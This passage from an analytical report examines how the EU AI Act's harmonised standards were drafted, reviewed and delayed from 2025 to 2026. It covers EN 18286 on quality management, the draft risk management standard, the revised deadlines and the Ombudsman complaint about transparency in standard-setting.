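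Companies expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10% to 20% of their founders' or managers' time, which is a lot for a start-up with fewer than 20 employees. A medical technology company estimated that certification alone would cost more than €200,000, and legal technology companies expected to pay €200,000 to €300,000 a year. Most interviewees thought it would take 12 months to comply with a single standard. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, which summarises the study, gives a range of 6 to 12 months.

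These figures are forecasts from a small group of companies, made before the main standards existed. Robert Kilian and Dominik Ebel, who co-wrote the study, also have an interest in the outcome. Kilian runs CertifAI, an AI testing company where Ebel works, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. The figures therefore can't establish what compliance will cost across the EU. The finding of uncertainty about evidence is more convincing, because the JRC's researchers identified the same need for clear criteria and tests.

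The brief addresses ambiguity well in principle. A standard written as it recommends would have told the manufacturer how to choose a validation method and what records to keep. The brief also says that clear requirements would reduce effort and uncertainty, especially for small and medium-sized companies. It is much less helpful on cost. It asks standards writers to be "mindful of the implementation burden" and expects a small set of core standards, but it doesn't estimate the cost or say how much evidence would be enough for a small company.

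Their approach may even raise costs, because choosing a metric, justifying a threshold and documenting both takes specialist staff, whereas checking a product against a fixed number is fairly cheap. Kilian and colleagues want JTC 21 to cut its list of roughly 35 standards drastically, and they would prefer more standards that set a required level of performance and let companies decide how to reach it. Setting required levels seems sensible for some technical properties, but for fairness it faces Gornet and Maxwell's objection.

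Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards define the tests and that separate profiles for each sector set the thresholds. A profile for clinical systems, for example, could specify the minimum share of ill patients that a tool must detect. The proposal fits the brief's allowance for sector-specific requirements and would spare each provider from inventing its own threshold. A profile for recruitment would be much harder to write, because its drafters would have to decide how many qualified people a tool may wrongly reject and how unevenly it may reject them across groups.

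## Draft reviews, delay and the first cited standard, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025, four months after the policy brief appeared, about a dozen officials from DG CNECT and the JRC reviewed all the draft harmonised standards for the AI Act. The European Commission described the review a year later in its reply to the Ombudsman. The officials found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The finished standards were due at the end of April, and a committee that works by consensus was unlikely to solve such problems in two months.

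### How the officials judged the drafts

The officials used a checklist that CEN-CENELEC and the Commission had agreed for "HAS consultants", the outside experts who often assess harmonised standards for the Commission. The Commission plans to use it again for the final review. A 2023 version, ETSI's *Checklist for standards in response to a standardization request*, applies to every sector except construction, so its criteria are not specific to AI. Several of them nevertheless resemble the advice in the 2024 brief:

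| Checklist criterion | Related advice in the brief |
|---|---|
| The requirements are coherent with EU law | Standards should serve the objectives of the Act |
| Users know which specification applies, with no room for arbitrary choices | Standards should be clear and prescriptive |
| The text does not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably | Abstract requirements that add little to the Act are counterproductive |
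| Tests are reproducible and can show compliance objectively | Standards should explain how to test a provider's choices |
| Requirements concern the design and properties of the product, not the provider's competence or resources | Standards should be oriented to systems and products |

The resemblance more likely arose because the JRC's researchers had applied to AI what the Commission expects of harmonised standards in general. It doesn't show that the officials judged the drafts against the brief, since the checklist is older than the brief and the Commission named only the checklist as the basis for the review.

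The checklist is stricter than the brief in one respect. It lets a standard leave a choice to the provider only if there is a "clear, objective and reproducible criterion for each choice", whereas the brief's test, that a choice be "demonstrably appropriate", leaves more to judgement. For example, a clause that required the provider of the invented recruitment tool to report overall accuracy or the rate of wrongful rejection, "as appropriate", would fail the checklist's test. A clause that required the rate of wrongful rejection whenever fewer than half of the applicants were qualified would pass, because two providers with the same data would make the same choice.

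The criterion on product design does not fit the AI Act well, because Article 17 regulates the provider's own policies and procedures, and a standard on that subject almost has to place requirements on the provider. Assessors can presumably deal with this by marking the criterion as not applicable, which the checklist allows.

Two of the problems from the February review match warnings in the brief, which had called for more prescriptive requirements and for standards that work together. JTC 21 had only four months to act on the brief, so the problems don't show that it ignored the advice. The Commission's account doesn't give examples or name the drafts concerned, so it isn't clear whether the requirements were too general or too detailed. They were more likely too general, given the brief's concern about abstract requirements.

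### From monitoring the committee to assessing its work

By February 2026 the Commission was describing the JRC's monitoring of JTC 21 in the past tense. Seven DG CNECT officials followed the committee as observers, five of them from unit A2 of the AI Office. The AI Office would assess the finished standards with support from the JRC. A few JRC staff still had access to the committee's document platform.

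JRC researchers had published their earlier comparisons under their own names, whereas in the February review JRC staff contributed to a Commission assessment. Their comments probably had more influence there, but outsiders have much less to examine. They can dispute the 2023 analysis of ISO/IEC 42001 but not comments on a draft that they haven't seen.

The Commission chose its own staff over outside consultants partly because consultants had often found problems late, when a standard was already up for citation. Officials who attend the meetings can object while the text is still easy to change. But unit A2 both advises the drafters and helps to judge the result, and an official who has spent two years telling a working group what the law requires may find it awkward to reject what the group produced. The JRC adds technical expertise but little independence, since it has also advised the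 standards writers.

### What EN 18286 requires instead of ISO/IEC 42001

The Commission had ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because of its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system. JTC 21 instead wrote a European standard, EN 18286, for that article.

CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 departs from the ISO approach in its definitions. It defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, where quality also includes what customers expect. An employer's satisfaction with the recruitment tool would therefore not count as evidence of quality. The draft defines risk as the Act does, and harm includes interference with fundamental rights. To judge severity, the provider considers how many people the harm would affect, whether anyone could put it right, and whether those at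 risk are under 18.

The provider must identify the legal requirements that apply, decide which AI systems its quality management system covers, and write a compliance strategy. The strategy must address the essential requirements, data management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Further clauses cover design, testing, suppliers and changes to the system.

The draft also has separate clauses for risks to the management system and risks that arise from the product. A standard for Article 17 has to deal with both. For example, the management system may stop working if the only employee who understands the recruitment tool's test procedure resigns, and applicants suffer if the tool rejects qualified people.

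Companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 don't have to start again. An annex to the draft shows how its clauses correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001, some of which the brief had described as reusable. A medical device company can likewise build the new requirements into its existing quality system. Another annex describes how to consult affected people about fundamental rights, but it is "informative", meaning it contains guidance, not binding requirements.

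EN 18286 sets out how the provider should organise compliance, but it doesn't replace standards on accuracy, data or human oversight. For each essential requirement, the draft allows the provider to use cited harmonised standards, common specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards, or its own technical solutions. When the Commission cited EN 18286, there were no other cited standards, and in February it had said that it was not planning common specifications. The provider of the recruitment tool could therefore have a well-documented procedure for testing the tool but no harmonised standard specifying which test to run.

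### From public enquiry to citation

The draft entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025, the first AI Act standard to do so, according to Longterm Wiki. CEN and CENELEC were by then trying to speed up the work. Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry* reports that they decided to allow direct publication after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual formal vote, and aimed to deliver the standards by the fourth quarter of 2026. EN 18286 nonetheless went through a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026.

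CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced the citation five days later, Ingenieros.es reported. The process took just under a year from enquiry to citation.

EN 18286 probably came first partly because it did not depend on other documents being finished. The October 2025 draft has no normative references, which are documents that a user must apply to follow the standard. Under the checklist, such documents must be available when the assessor examines the standard.

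The precise coverage of the presumption of conformity depends on the citation decision and on Annex ZA of EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents the standard as a clearer route to showing conformity with the Act, "especially Article 17". But a recital in the European Commission's 2025 standardisation request describes the presumption as applying to the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, a range that does not include Article 17.

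On a strict reading of that recital, a quality management standard could support little presumption of conformity. The Commission evidently takes a broader view, because it considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could support a presumption for Article 17 and rejected the standard because of its content. Even on the broader view, the provider of the recruitment tool would benefit only with respect to its management system.

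### The draft standard on risk management

The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, is a better test of whether JTC 21 has dealt with the JRC's most serious objection from 2023, to the ISO concept of risk.

The May 2026 draft is a clear improvement on that point. According to iTeh Standards, it covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its scope states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It follows established principles of product safety risk management. The brief had recommended drawing on standards for other product safety laws. ISO 31000, the general ISO standard on risk management, appears only in an informative annex.

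The provider of the recruitment tool would start with the tool's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse, such as an employer letting it reject people without human review. It would then identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk. Where necessary, it would reduce the risk and check that the measure worked. It would have to judge the remaining risks individually and then together, and keep collecting information after the sale. The draft has a chapter on testing, including tests in real-world conditions. The brief had included a request for tests of whether safeguards work.

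The draft requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify any levels. One annex discusses criteria for interferences with fundamental rights and another discusses the evidence behind them, but both are informative, meaning they set no requirements. Two careful providers could still differ, with one accepting a 10% rate of wrongful rejection and the other 25%.

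This follows the brief's general approach of regulating how the provider chooses. Gornet and Maxwell would probably prefer it to a fixed fairness threshold, but it may not satisfy the checklist's rule against arbitrary choices. "Objective" criteria for acceptable discrimination are hard to imagine without a value judgement behind them, and the draft leaves that judgement to the company selling the product.

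The risk management standard also went to public enquiry late, on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months after the deadline of 12 February 2025. Publication is planned for 30 March 2027. If the Commission again took three months to cite the standard, providers would have about five months before the high-risk requirements began to apply. Most of Kilian and colleagues' interviewees expected to need more than twice that long. Providers can prepare from the draft, but CEN and CENELEC may change it without notice.

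The draft could be delayed further because it refers normatively to the first part of JTC 21's trustworthiness framework, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight and was itself unfinished in May 2026. Under the checklist, a draft receives "conditional compliance" if the only problem is the dates of its references to linked standards. If the final text still refers to an unfinished draft in a clause with legal effect, the assessment becomes "lack of compliance". The drawback of putting several subjects into one framework is that other standards have to wait for it.

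CEN-CENELEC's announcement of EN 18286 in 2026 still presented standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as work to come.

### New deadlines

In its 2024 work programme for European standardisation, the Commission announced that it intended to revise the first standardisation request, which predated the final Act. The missed deadline of April 2025 was another reason for a second request. That request, C(2025)3871, obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how well small companies and civil society can take part.

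A new request could not get the standards ready before August 2026. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. Legislators then amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation's opening recitals list the "delayed preparation of standards" among the lessons from the Act's first years.

The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months later than before, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stand-alone systems' obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight stay the same, as Mills reported. Legislators also kept the separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, which began to apply on 2 August 2026.

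The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but won't change automatically if the standards are delayed again. Because of the extension, a job applicant rejected by a biased tool in early 2027, for example, won't have the protection that would have applied under the original timetable.

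The problem extends beyond AI. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to make European standardisation faster and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

### The complaint about secrecy and industry influence

While the drafts were running late, Corporate Europe Observatory challenged how JTC 21 wrote them. In July 2025 it complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was not ensuring transparency and accountability in the development of AI standards, and that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

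Its legal argument relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the process of writing such standards should also follow the principles of the rule of law.

The Commission replied that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only after citation. It argued that until then the judgment on public access doesn't apply to drafts, agendas or minutes, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also said it did not hold the experts' affiliations. The platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

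This argument is coherent, but it has the odd practical result that the public gets its strongest right to see the text after the important choices have been made. The public enquiry helps because it lets anyone comment on a draft, but it doesn't show who proposed a clause or which alternatives the committee rejected.

On industry dominance, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence. The Commission acknowledged that it had no official statistics on participation, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, which is what the complainant wanted to know. A headcount is also a poor measure of who has time to draft text and attend every meeting.

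The Commission was more convincing on conflicts of interest. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no such conflict. In JTC 21, that would exclude companies that build AI systems, along with much of the technical knowledge needed to write the standards. But this objection doesn't apply to disclosure, because an engineer from a large AI company could still take part if the public knew who employed them.

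In April 2026 European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho wrote to the Commission that its reply had clarified its oversight of the process but that important questions about transparency remained. In the letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had ruled on finished standards and taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness.

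Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, carries out a "meaningful substantive review" of standards before approving them, and has made efforts to involve civil society. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of non-binding suggestions.

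The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't establish that JTC 21 has a fair balance of interests. It also makes the system's justification depend more on the Commission's internal assessment, to which JRC staff contribute. If outsiders can't follow the drafting, they rely on the people doing that assessment to catch clauses that favour industry over the people the Act protects.
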